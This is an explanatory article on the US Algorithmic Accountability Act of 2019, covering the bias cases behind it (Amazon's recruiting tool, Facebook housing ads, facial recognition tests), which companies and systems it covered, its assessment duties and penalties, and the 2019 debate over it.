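# The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019

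## The hiring, housing and facial recognition cases behind the bill

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 was a bill in the United States Congress that would have required large companies to check their automated decision systems for bias, inaccuracy and risks to privacy and security, and to correct the problems they found. The bill defined an automated decision system as any computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers or helps a person make one. Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey introduced the bill on 10 April 2019, and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York led the effort in the House. All three were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the Senate. According to the U.S. Congress record of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and never left it.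 The House version had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, but did not get past a subcommittee, and neither chamber voted on the bill.

The bill would have put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of writing and enforcing the rules. The FTC protects consumers and polices competition. It investigates companies for unfair or deceptive practices and can take them to court. Clarke thought it was the natural choice because it "has the finger on the pulse of what's happening to consumers", O'Brien reported in *Democrats want feds to target the ‘black box’ of AI bias*, an Associated Press story.

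Companies would have had to produce impact assessments. An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's design, data, benefits and risks, and of the steps its owner takes to reduce those risks. The idea had a recent European model. Barbanel, in *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, described the bill as influenced by California's new privacy law and by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 35 of the GDPR obliges an organisation to carry out an assessment before it begins any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Three kinds of processing always trigger the duty:

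- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects;
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible places.

The organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out its safeguards. If the risk would stay high despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before processing starts.

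### The sponsors' reasons

In the press release from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), Clarke argued that "algorithms have authors" and can carry the biases of the people who write them. In a statement to the Senate, Wyden (2019) likewise argued that people build the calculations and supply the data, and that people are biased whether they know it or not. He acknowledged that algorithms often benefit consumers and had helped create thousands of American companies, and said he did not want to slow their adoption. But he argued that companies and the government were doing far too little to look for discriminatory effects.

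In machine learning, developers give a program many past cases and their outcomes, such as job applications and who got the job. The program finds the features associated with success and gives them weight when it scores new cases. If earlier managers preferred men, features more common among men also gain weight. Deleting the gender field does not fix this, because a college, a sports club or a turn of phrase can convey much of the same information.

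Such a system can produce what US lawyers call disparate impact, a disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule or system that does not mention that group. For example, a minimum height for a job excludes far more women than men. Disparate treatment, the other main kind of discrimination in US law, means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait.

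Booker argued that housing discrimination had become harder to detect. In 1969 his parents encountered real estate steering, the practice of guiding Black couples away from certain neighbourhoods, and they prevailed with the help of local advocates and federal legislation. Booker said that in 2019 the same discrimination could consist of "houses that you never know are for sale". This is harder to notice than being turned away by an agent, because people don't know about advertisements they were never shown.

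The Trump administration also wanted trustworthy algorithms, but it planned to pursue them mostly by strengthening technical standards that industry already helped write. Wyden rejected that approach in an interview with O'Brien, saying, "Self-regulation clearly has failed here."

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The sponsors' hiring example came from a Reuters story published six months earlier. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon had set up a team in Edinburgh, and from 2014 its specialists built programs to score job applicants from one to five stars. They made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

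The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", such as one listing the captaincy of a women's chess club, and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common technical skills and raised scores for verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

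Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but the people Dastin interviewed said the models might still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

It is unclear how much harm the tool did. Amazon said that it "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at them but never relied on them alone. The case is therefore better evidence of how a hiring tool can become biased than of harm to applicants. It also offers some support for self-regulation, since Amazon tested its own system, found the bias and eventually abandoned the project without being legally required to. However, the public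 learned of it only because insiders talked to a reporter. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, because applicants might never know that a machine had scored them.

### Facebook's housing advertisements

The housing case was more recent. On 28 March 2019 the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in housing advertisements. HUD (2019) made two different accusations.

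HUD alleged that Facebook's targeting tools, which let advertisers choose who may see an advertisement, allowed them to exclude people Facebook had classified as parents, born outside America, non-Christian, or interested in Hispanic culture or accessibility. Advertisers could also show an advertisement only to men or only to women, or draw a red line on a map around neighbourhoods they wanted to exclude.

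The other accusation concerned delivery, the stage at which Facebook chooses who within the advertiser's selected audience actually sees the advertisement. HUD alleged that Facebook combined data on users' behaviour on and off its platforms, used machine learning to group similar users, and predicted how each user would respond. Those groups could reproduce the classes that the Fair Housing Act protects, even when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

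The bill's sponsors cited only HUD's accusation about ad targeting in their press release, although its accusation about ad delivery fits their argument better. Facebook had already agreed, in a settlement with the ACLU and others, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, according to the Associated Press story *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019). The settlement did not address delivery. Facebook said it had been eager to settle with HUD too, but that the department insisted on access to user data without adequate safeguards. It also maintained that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated.

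Evidence came within days from *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). The researchers spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements as ordinary customers. They kept the audience, budget and timing the same and varied the content, so any difference in who saw two advertisements had to come from how Facebook delivered them. Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another, then inferred viewers' likely race from where each advertisement appeared. They did not count the deliveries outside those markets, which were about a tenth of the total.

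For the employment test, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. The audience for the lumber industry advertisements was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor advertisements was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, one advertisement for supermarket cashiers had an 85% female audience and one for taxi drivers had a 75% Black audience. All the advertisements ran at the same time with the same targeting and bidding, so competition from other advertisers cannot explain the differences.

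The researchers tested whether viewers had caused the skew by clicking on what appealed to them. They used pictures of stereotypically male or female interest, made almost transparent so that a person saw only a white square. When they opened the audience to all US users, men still made up about 58% of those shown the advertisements with masculine pictures and about 44% of those shown the ones with feminine pictures. Viewers could hardly have reacted to pictures they could not see, so the likely cause is that Facebook's software classified each image and predicted who would want it.

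Budget also affected who saw the ads. With identical content, campaigns with very low budgets reached audiences that were over 55% men, while those with high budgets reached audiences that were under 45% men. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach and that low bidders lose the auctions to show them ads.

Ali and colleagues advertised homes to rent and to buy, from fixer-uppers to luxury properties, and ran each advertisement twice with the races swapped between regions to cancel out local tastes. Although the targeting was identical, some advertisements reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others one as low as 51%. A generic advertisement that linked to Google also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, so the housing advertisements that departed from this baseline were those that reached relatively more white users. The researchers said they could not draw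 conclusions about housing advertisements in general.

#### How the case ended

Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD referred the matter to the Justice Department, which sued and settled with the company, by then called Meta, in June 2022. The government alleged disparate treatment, because Meta's algorithms used protected traits, and disparate impact, because they affected protected groups differently. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act and a trivial sum for a company of its size. It also agreed to drop a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a system to reduce the skew in housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing in the agreement, and no court ruled on whether its delivery system had broken the law.

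Meta named the new software the Variance Reduction System. While an advertisement runs, the system compares each group's share of the views with its share of the people eligible to see the advertisement, and raises or lowers Meta's automatic bids to bring the two closer. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but men account for 40% of the views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code. The targets, which the Justice Department announced in January 2023, were a variance of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements and by estimated race for 81.0%.

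*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of the system using 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one of each pair run with the system on and the other with it off. Racial variance, the system's own measure, exceeded 10% in all 18 race comparisons without the system and fell below 10% in all 18 with it. The corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six closer comparisons, both groups saw less of the advertisement than without the system. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but in the study's trial with those labels the variance stayed above 10%, close to the result with no correction.

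Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the targets. The settlement counts views, not people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would score as perfectly balanced. It also counts every advertisement above a minimum size equally, so Meta could meet the race target while leaving out the largest 19%. In a sample of political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The researchers did not show that Meta exploits either gap. The outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, would have trouble finding out because it works from Meta's figures.

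The U.S. government told the court that the settlement's term would end on 27 June 2026. Meta's obligations lasted only as long as the term, so unless the court extended it, any correction of housing advertisements since then has been voluntary.

In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the NCSHA noted in *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. But in January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to remove its rules for judging such claims. *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explained that this would leave courts to decide the claims without the agency's guidance. Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September with guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, and the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) welcomed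 it.

### Facial recognition

The bill applied to facial recognition because its criteria for high-risk systems covered biometric data and the monitoring of public places. O'Brien gave face-detecting technology as an example of what companies would have to test, and mentioned studies of systems that "misidentify darker-skinned women". Facial recognition does not appear in the sponsors' press release or Wyden's Senate statement.

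The best known of the facial recognition cases is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This is probably partly because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test faces and 86.2% of another, so a developer could score well on either while failing on darker faces. Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person, though, and the study did not measure false identifications.

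In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching product, to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the software falsely matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Members of colour were overrepresented among the false matches, and six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, according to the ACLU release *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018). The test cost $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*.

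At its default settings, Amazon's product falsely matched about 5% of the members of Congress. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false matches but missed more true ones, so the figure applies only to this product at those settings. The ACLU was worried about police use, but the FTC has no authority over police departments. The bill could have applied to Amazon as the seller, but not to officers acting on a match.

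Both tests date from 2018, so their results are weak evidence about products on sale in 2026. Accuracy was already improving when the bill appeared. O'Brien reported that dozens of developers had submitted their software that year to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and that the results showed significant gains over earlier years. However, participation was voluntary, and overall accuracy can rise while one group still suffers far more errors than another.

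## Which companies and systems the bill covered, and what it required

The bill would have imposed duties only on companies that fell within the FTC's jurisdiction, met at least one of four coverage tests, and ran a system the bill classed as high-risk. It left most of the detail to the FTC.

### The four coverage tests

The bill covered any business within the FTC's jurisdiction that:

- averaged more than $50 million a year in gross receipts over three tax years;
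- held or controlled personal information on more than 1 million consumers or 1 million consumer devices;
- was under the control of a company that met either of those tests; or
- was a data broker, meaning a business that collects information on people who are not its customers or employees in order to sell it or give others access to it.

Gross receipts are income before expenses, so a company could lose money every year and still meet the first test. The averaging matters for growing firms. A firm with receipts of $40 million, $50 million and $63 million would average (40 + 50 + 63) ÷ 3 = $51 million, so the bill would cover it even though it passed $50 million in only one year. If its receipts in the first two years had been $30 million and $45 million, the average would be $46 million and the firm would not meet the test.

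The other tests could bring in much smaller businesses, as these invented examples show.

| Business | Average receipts | People whose data it holds | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring start-up | $8 million | 1.2 million applicants | Yes, because of the amount of data |
| App maker controlled by a retailer with $900 million in receipts | $2 million | 5,000 users | Yes, because of the retailer |
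| Data broker | $3 million | 40,000 people | Yes, because it is a data broker |
| Landlord | $20 million | 30,000 tenants | No |

The landlord probably doesn't screen its own tenants, though. It may buy a score from a vendor that keeps files on millions of renters. Because those renters aren't its customers or employees, the vendor might count as a data broker even if it kept few files. The vendor, not the landlord, would then have to assess the score.

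O'Brien's Associated Press story wrongly reported that the bill exempted companies making less than $50 million a year unless they were data brokers with information on at least 1 million consumers. Being a data broker and having data on that many consumers were separate tests, and meeting either was enough. The bill therefore covered both the hiring start-up, which is not a broker, and the small broker, which has data on fewer than 1 million consumers. MacCarthy's *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) also read the bill as covering brokers regardless of their revenue or how many people they had data on. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) described the bill as imposing duties on "large firms", which was only partly right because the bill also covered these smaller companies.

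### Businesses outside the FTC's jurisdiction

The bill covered only businesses already under the FTC's jurisdiction, as defined in section 45(a)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. That definition excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers (transport and communications companies that serve the general public) and some activities of meatpackers and livestock dealers. It also excludes most non-profits, because the law defines a corporation as a body organised for its own profit or that of its members, as the FTC (2025) explains in a memo on its powers.

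Law firms disagreed about which companies the bill covered. Jones Day's *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) said that the bill would affect banks and insurance companies. This is wrong about banks themselves, although the FTC does have authority over nonbank companies in the same corporate group as a bank, according to the U.S. Code (2022). Whether the bill covered insurers is less clear. The FTC lists insurance companies among the exceptions to its authority, and Crowell & Moring's *Algorithmic Accountability Act Reflects Growing Interest in Regulation of AI* (2019) called it "questionable" whether the bill could apply to them directly, because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law on insurance.

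These exclusions affect the sponsors' own examples. Wyden told the Senate that algorithms could determine whether Americans "are approved for a home mortgage, or even sent to jail".

The FTC has jurisdiction over independent mortgage companies, which don't take deposits, and the bill would have covered those that met one of its tests. Independent mortgage companies made 56.4% of the main mortgages that people took out in 2019 to buy a home to live in, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *FFIEC Announces Availability of 2019 Data on Mortgage Lending*. But the bill wouldn't have helped an applicant whose own bank turned her down, unless the bank had bought its scoring software from a covered company.

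The jail example fits much worse because courts are not companies, and the FTC cannot regulate a state's acts of government. The agency once issued a rule declaring certain state restrictions on optometrists to be unfair practices. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in *California State Board of Optometry v. Federal Trade Commission* (1990) because Congress had never clearly given the agency power over states acting as sovereigns. Sentencing a defendant is at least as much an act of government as licensing an optometrist, and the 2019 bill did not give the FTC that power. As with police use of face matching, the bill could have covered only the seller of the software, and a judge could have kept using a risk score whatever the seller's assessment found.

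### Which systems were high-risk

Wyden described the bill's target as "highly sensitive algorithms", but the definitions were wider than that suggests. An automated decision system could use machine learning, statistics or "other data processing", so a simple scoring formula would count. Jones Day gave the example of product recommendations based on a shopper's past purchases. A company had to assess such a system only if it was high-risk, which meant that it met at least one of five criteria:

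1. It poses a significant risk to the privacy or security of personal information, or a significant risk of contributing to inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions.
2. It makes or informs decisions based on extensive evaluation of people, such as predictions of their work performance, finances, health, behaviour or movements, and those decisions alter their legal rights or otherwise affect them significantly.
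3. It involves sensitive information about a significant number of consumers. The list includes race, religion, political opinions, health, gender, sexual orientation, biometric data, and arrests or convictions.
4. It systematically monitors a large, publicly accessible physical place.
5. It meets any other criterion that the FTC adds by regulation.

A hiring tool that scores applicants meets the second criterion because it predicts work performance and its scores can keep someone from getting a job. This holds even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because the bill included systems that only help a person decide. On this reading, Amazon's recruiting tool would have qualified if recruiters had used it.

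It is less clear whether the bill covered software that decides who sees housing advertisements. Such software predicts people's interests and behaviour, but the FTC would have had to decide whether not seeing one advertisement has a "significant" effect on a person. The third criterion might not help, since a system can sort people by race without holding any information labelled as race. The first criterion fits best, given the evidence of skewed delivery on Facebook, but it would have required a company to decide that its system posed a significant risk of bias before carrying out the study meant to measure that risk.

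A shop that uses cameras to recognise faces is handling biometric data, so it would meet the third criterion if it scanned a "significant number" of people, and it might also meet the fourth if the shop was "large". The bill defined neither term. A shopping centre would probably count as large and a corner shop probably would not, but many shops fall in between. A corner shop with modest receipts and a few thousand faces on file would fail the coverage tests anyway, so neither criterion would apply to it.

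The third criterion could also have covered some quite harmless software, because it did not require the decisions involved to be important. For example, a clothing retailer that recommends products to 2 million customers partly on the basis of gender is using listed information about many people.

The sponsors' press release was about homes, jobs and credit, but MacCarthy, writing for a group that studies online speech, concluded that social media platforms' moderation software also "clearly" met the definition of a high-risk system. Such software may classify a person as a member of a hate group based on their behaviour, and the platform may then ban them. MacCarthy thought that if the software flagged users from a protected group more often than others, the platform might have to justify using it and show that no alternative would serve the same purpose with less effect on that group.

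The bill had a separate, lighter duty for information systems, meaning any process, automated or not, that handles personal information but doesn't make or inform decisions. A company with a high-risk information system had to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which looked only at how well the system protected privacy and security. For example, a customer database of health purchases could need an assessment even if no program used it to make decisions.

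### What an assessment had to contain

An impact assessment had to examine the system and how the company developed it, including the design and the training data, for effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. It had four required parts:

- a detailed description of the system, its design, its training data and its purpose;
- an assessment of its benefits and costs in light of that purpose;
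- an assessment of the risks to privacy and security, and of the risk of inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions;
- the measures the company would take to reduce those risks.

In weighing a system's benefits and costs, the company had to consider whether it was collecting more data than it needed, how long it kept the data and the results, and who received the results. It also had to consider what consumers could find out about the system, and whether they could see its results and correct or object to them. These factors, which Barbanel listed in full, are more specific than anything the bill provided on bias. But the company only had to take them into account, and the bill did not give a rejected applicant a right to see or challenge her score.

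A company would have had to assess a new high-risk system before putting it into use. For existing systems, the FTC would have decided how often assessments were necessary. In a case like Amazon's, a company that abandoned a biased tool before using it would not have had to assess it. The bill would have mattered more for a company about to launch such a tool without testing it.

A company that buys its software could find the assessments difficult, because the vendor may not want to reveal the training data. Jones Day advised such companies to learn how their vendors deal with bias and to try to limit their own liability by contract. It also noted that a company could not avoid the assessments by having consumers sign waivers.

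The company had to consult outside auditors and technology experts "if reasonably possible", and had to "reasonably address in a timely manner" whatever the assessment found. Wyden told the Senate that companies would have to "correct any issues they discover", a stronger duty than the one in the bill's text. A company might argue that it had reasonably addressed a bias by reducing it, or by warning the people who relied on the system. But MacCarthy thought the FTC could read the same words strictly. If men saw an advertisement for high-paying jobs more often than women did, the agency could conclude that the only reasonable remedy was to give both roughly the same chance of seeing it. MacCarthy called this a substantial intrusion into the advertising market, but one within the FTC's authority under the bill.

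### How companies would have measured bias

The bill required companies to look for bias, unfairness and discrimination without defining any of them. MacCarthy expected the FTC to address this with methods that it or the companies already used. Under the FTC's statutory test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

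For bias and discrimination, MacCarthy expected something like the disparate impact analysis that many employers carry out to reduce their legal risk. In that analysis, an employer checks whether a policy disproportionately affects one group, then whether the policy serves a valid purpose, and then whether an alternative would serve that purpose with less effect on the group.

A common tool for the first stage is the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978 on hiring tests. Take the rate at which each group succeeds and divide it by the rate for the most successful group. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a company hires 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 30 of 500 Black applicants. The rates are 10% and 6%, and

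0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 0.6,

which is below 0.8. To reach the threshold the company would have had to hire 8% of the Black applicants, or 40 people. Failing the rule does not prove illegal discrimination. It means that the company should go on to the other two stages.

The rule is unreliable when the numbers are small. If an employer hires two of ten men and one of ten women, the ratio is 0.5, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1. The rule also works badly for some of the systems the bill covered. If face recognition software correctly identifies 99% of white customers and 95% of Black customers, the ratio of the success rates is 0.96, which passes easily, but the error rate is five times as high for Black customers (5% against 1%). Unless the FTC's rules prescribed a measure, a company could choose the one that gave it a good result.

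MacCarthy's prediction was reasonable in 2019, but the federal government has since turned against disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the 1978 guidelines relied on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with the change to take effect in January 2027. Even so, experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) said employers should not take this as permission to stop checking their hiring for adverse impact.

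The FTC itself followed in August, Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that bringing discrimination cases without evidence of intent exceeds its authority and in effect makes companies take race into account. An FTC with that view would be unlikely to write the rules MacCarthy expected. Because the bill left the agency to define the key terms, their meaning could also change with the agency's leadership.

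### Rulemaking, penalties and lawsuits

The FTC would have had two years after enactment to issue regulations, and companies would not have had to carry out assessments until it did. The bill would have let the agency use the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which is less demanding than the one for the FTC's rules on unfair and deceptive practices. For those rules, according to the FTC memo, the agency must first have reason to believe that a practice is "prevalent" and must offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination.

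Breaking the new rules would have counted as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC can ask a federal court to impose a civil penalty on a company that breaks such a rule if the company knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that its conduct was prohibited. The maximum in the statute is still $10,000 per violation, but the FTC adjusts it for inflation and set it at $42,530 from 14 February 2019, two months before the sponsors introduced the bill (FTC, 2019).

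Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. At $42,530 a day, the maximum penalty for knowingly going without a required assessment would be about $4.25 million for 100 days and $15.5 million for a full year. The full-year figure is nearly a third of annual receipts for a company just above the $50 million threshold, but a very small share for the largest technology companies. A court would rarely have to impose the maximum. The U.S. Code requires it to consider the company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay, and the penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business. The FTC can also sue to recover consumers' losses from a violation without showing that the company knew about the rule.

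State attorneys general and other officials authorised by a state could have sued in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. They could have enforced the bill even if the FTC lacked the staff or interest to do so. The bill gave individuals no right to sue. A woman who thought a hiring tool had marked her down could have complained to the FTC or her attorney general, or sued under existing discrimination law, where she would still have faced the difficulty of proving what the tool had done. The bill also left state law in place, so states could have imposed stricter duties.

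### Who would have seen the assessments

The bill left the decision to publish an assessment to each company's "sole discretion". It did not require companies to reveal their source code or explain how their algorithms worked.

The bill required companies to produce assessments but not to file them with anyone. Some lawyers nevertheless believed that the FTC would receive them. Crowell & Moring wrote that companies with high-risk systems "must provide the FTC with" the four parts of an assessment: a description of the system, a cost-benefit analysis, a risk assessment and their plans to reduce the risks. The bill's requirement was weaker than that of the GDPR, which requires companies to consult the regulator about the most serious risks.

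The FTC can already demand documents and written answers from a company it is investigating, and it can order companies to file special reports even when it does not suspect a specific violation. MacCarthy thought it "highly likely" that the agency would require access to the results, and perhaps to the studies themselves. But unless the FTC wrote that requirement into its rules, it would have had to know which companies to ask.

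## What supporters and critics said in 2019

People in the 2019 debate disagreed mostly about how to remedy bias in automated decisions, and few denied that it could occur. Even Walter Copan, who directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Trump administration, told O'Brien that consumers were "essentially flying blind".

Three groups endorsed the bill in the press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law liked that the bill was compulsory. It argued that because algorithms depend on human data, they will be biased as long as people are, and that the bill would "force companies to reckon with that reality".

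Data for Black Lives, a movement of organisers and scientists, praised the bill's emphasis on accountability and public education. It said automated systems harm parents seeking good schools and Black mothers dealing with hospitals. The bill would have helped these people less than the endorsement suggests, because public schools and most non-profit hospitals are outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

The National Hispanic Media Coalition valued transparency. Its general counsel, Francella Ochillo, said algorithms determine who gets a job interview and how much people pay online, while the public knows little about how companies use personal data. But the bill let companies keep their assessments private, so it didn't guarantee as much transparency as she hoped for.

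The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, welcomed the bill's aim without formally endorsing it. EPIC's *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) noted that the group had already urged Congress to require fairness assessments before anyone adopts an automated decision tool. The bill would have imposed roughly that requirement on new high-risk systems.

### Whether discrimination law was already enough

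Clarke said in the press release that algorithms "shouldn't have an exemption from our anti-discrimination laws". MacCarthy replied that they had no such exemption. The laws on hiring, credit and housing apply whether a company uses an old statistical formula or the latest machine learning. The sponsors' own example showed this, since HUD had charged Facebook under the existing Fair Housing Act.

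MacCarthy concluded that the bill mattered most where the law was unclear or didn't apply. He gave three examples: a bank's website that shows the best credit card offers only to people who look like good credit risks, job advertisements that reach fewer women than men, and facial recognition that works less well on Black faces. The bill left all three for the FTC to settle.

Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, was more critical of existing law. In *Written Testimony of Rashida Richardson*, Richardson (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that discrimination laws tend to focus on individual acts and are poorly suited to bias that comes from data or design. In her written answers in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-572*, she added that it was uncertain whether an employer might be liable under Title VII for changing how it used Facebook's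 advertising tools after learning that the results were discriminatory. The bill would have required companies to address such results without specifying whether the correction was legal.

MacCarthy and Richardson both used Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as evidence. MacCarthy thought it showed that existing law was working, because Amazon knew the legal risk, tested the tool and dropped it. But the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random, which gave Amazon a good commercial reason to drop it. Richardson pointed out that even Amazon, with all its resources, had been unable to fix the bias, while start-ups were selling similar services. If Amazon had sold its tool to other employers, she argued, the law would not have required those employers to check it.

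Clarke was therefore wrong about the law, but she had a point about its enforcement, because the bill would have made companies look for evidence that rejected applicants have trouble finding on their own.

The law scholars Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst praised the bill in the New York Times in May 2019, but thought it too weak. According to MacCarthy, they wanted additional enforcement and a clearer statement that algorithmic bias is illegal. Such a statement could have let the law itself settle some unclear cases, instead of leaving them to whoever ran the FTC. But Congress would then have had to agree on what bias means, and MacCarthy feared that such improvements "might be the enemy of the good" for a bill that already had little chance of passing.

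### Public access to the assessments

Kaminski and Selbst also wanted more public input and openness. They thought the bill's requirement to consult outsiders only where "reasonably possible" was too narrow. They accepted that full disclosure could expose trade secrets or help people game a system, and suggested an FTC report as a compromise. Kaminski (2022) later distinguished assessments that help a company manage its own risks, which the 2019 bill mostly required, from assessments that make it accountable to the public.

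In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, given to the House science committee, AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker (2019) asked Congress to require assessments in both government and business before anyone buys or uses a system, with a review by the communities it would affect most. She also wanted companies to waive trade secrecy claims that obstruct oversight, and to disclose which systems they use in decisions about consumers and who built those systems.

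Whittaker's examples show why she cared so much about timing. Tenants in rent-stabilised buildings in Brooklyn learned of their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance only because he had to apply to a state agency, which wrote to them. They objected, and the plan stalled. She argued that tenants in other buildings might have found out only after the landlord had signed the contract. In Arkansas, an error in the software that allocated home care to disabled and ill people left some of them without food or help to turn over in bed. The problem might have continued if a legal aid group had not sued and examined the system.

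The bill would have done little in either case. The Arkansas case involved a state government using software for its own programme, and the Brooklyn landlord might have been too small for the bill to cover. Even if covered, the landlord could have written an assessment without telling the tenants. Whittaker cited the bill only in a footnote, as an example of governments considering AI Now's approach. That approach combined review by a public agency with public comment, and the bill required neither.

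Google warned in written answers to the U.S. Senate that publishing the full code behind its products would help people manipulate them and tell ordinary users very little. This is a reasonable argument against publishing code, but a company can describe its tests, results and corrections without revealing its code.

Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, who opposed much of the bill, also wanted companies to publish their assessments, with proprietary details removed. He expected organisations such as Consumer Reports to turn the assessments into simple recommendations, and companies to compete by reducing the risks.

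That could work for a product people choose, such as a budgeting app. It would work less well for hiring or tenant screening, where the employer or landlord chooses the software and the applicant has to accept it. Publication could still help applicants by giving journalists and lawyers something to investigate. However, a company might write a less candid assessment if it knew critics would read it.

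### Whether the bill held algorithms to a higher standard

New objected mainly that the bill covered only automated decisions. He argued that if a decision could seriously harm someone, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program made it. In his view, singling out algorithms would imply that they are less trustworthy than people and would discourage companies from using them. *U.S. lawmakers propose bill to fight bias in tech companies' algorithms* (Dastin, 2019) reported that Daniel Castro, who heads the Center, had said much the same on the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

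The argument is strongest where the software is better than the people it replaces. Suppose a company's managers reject qualified Black applicants twice as often as equally qualified white applicants, and a program would cut the gap in half. The bill would have required the company to assess the program but not the managers' decisions, so the company might keep the worse method to avoid the extra cost.

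Wyden told the Senate that algorithms "can be as discriminatory as the humans they have begun to replace", according to the Congressional Record (2019). There are also good reasons to examine software separately, because one program can apply the same mistake to millions of people, and a company can rerun it on the same applications with one detail changed, a test that is hard to run on a human manager. The bill required companies to study their algorithms but not to make them fairer than people.

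A company would not have been exempt if a manager approved each score, so the only way to avoid the duty was to stop using the software. New's preferred solution was to extend the duty to all high-risk decisions, including those made without software. This would have removed the double standard but made the law much broader, and he acknowledged that Congress was unlikely to do it.

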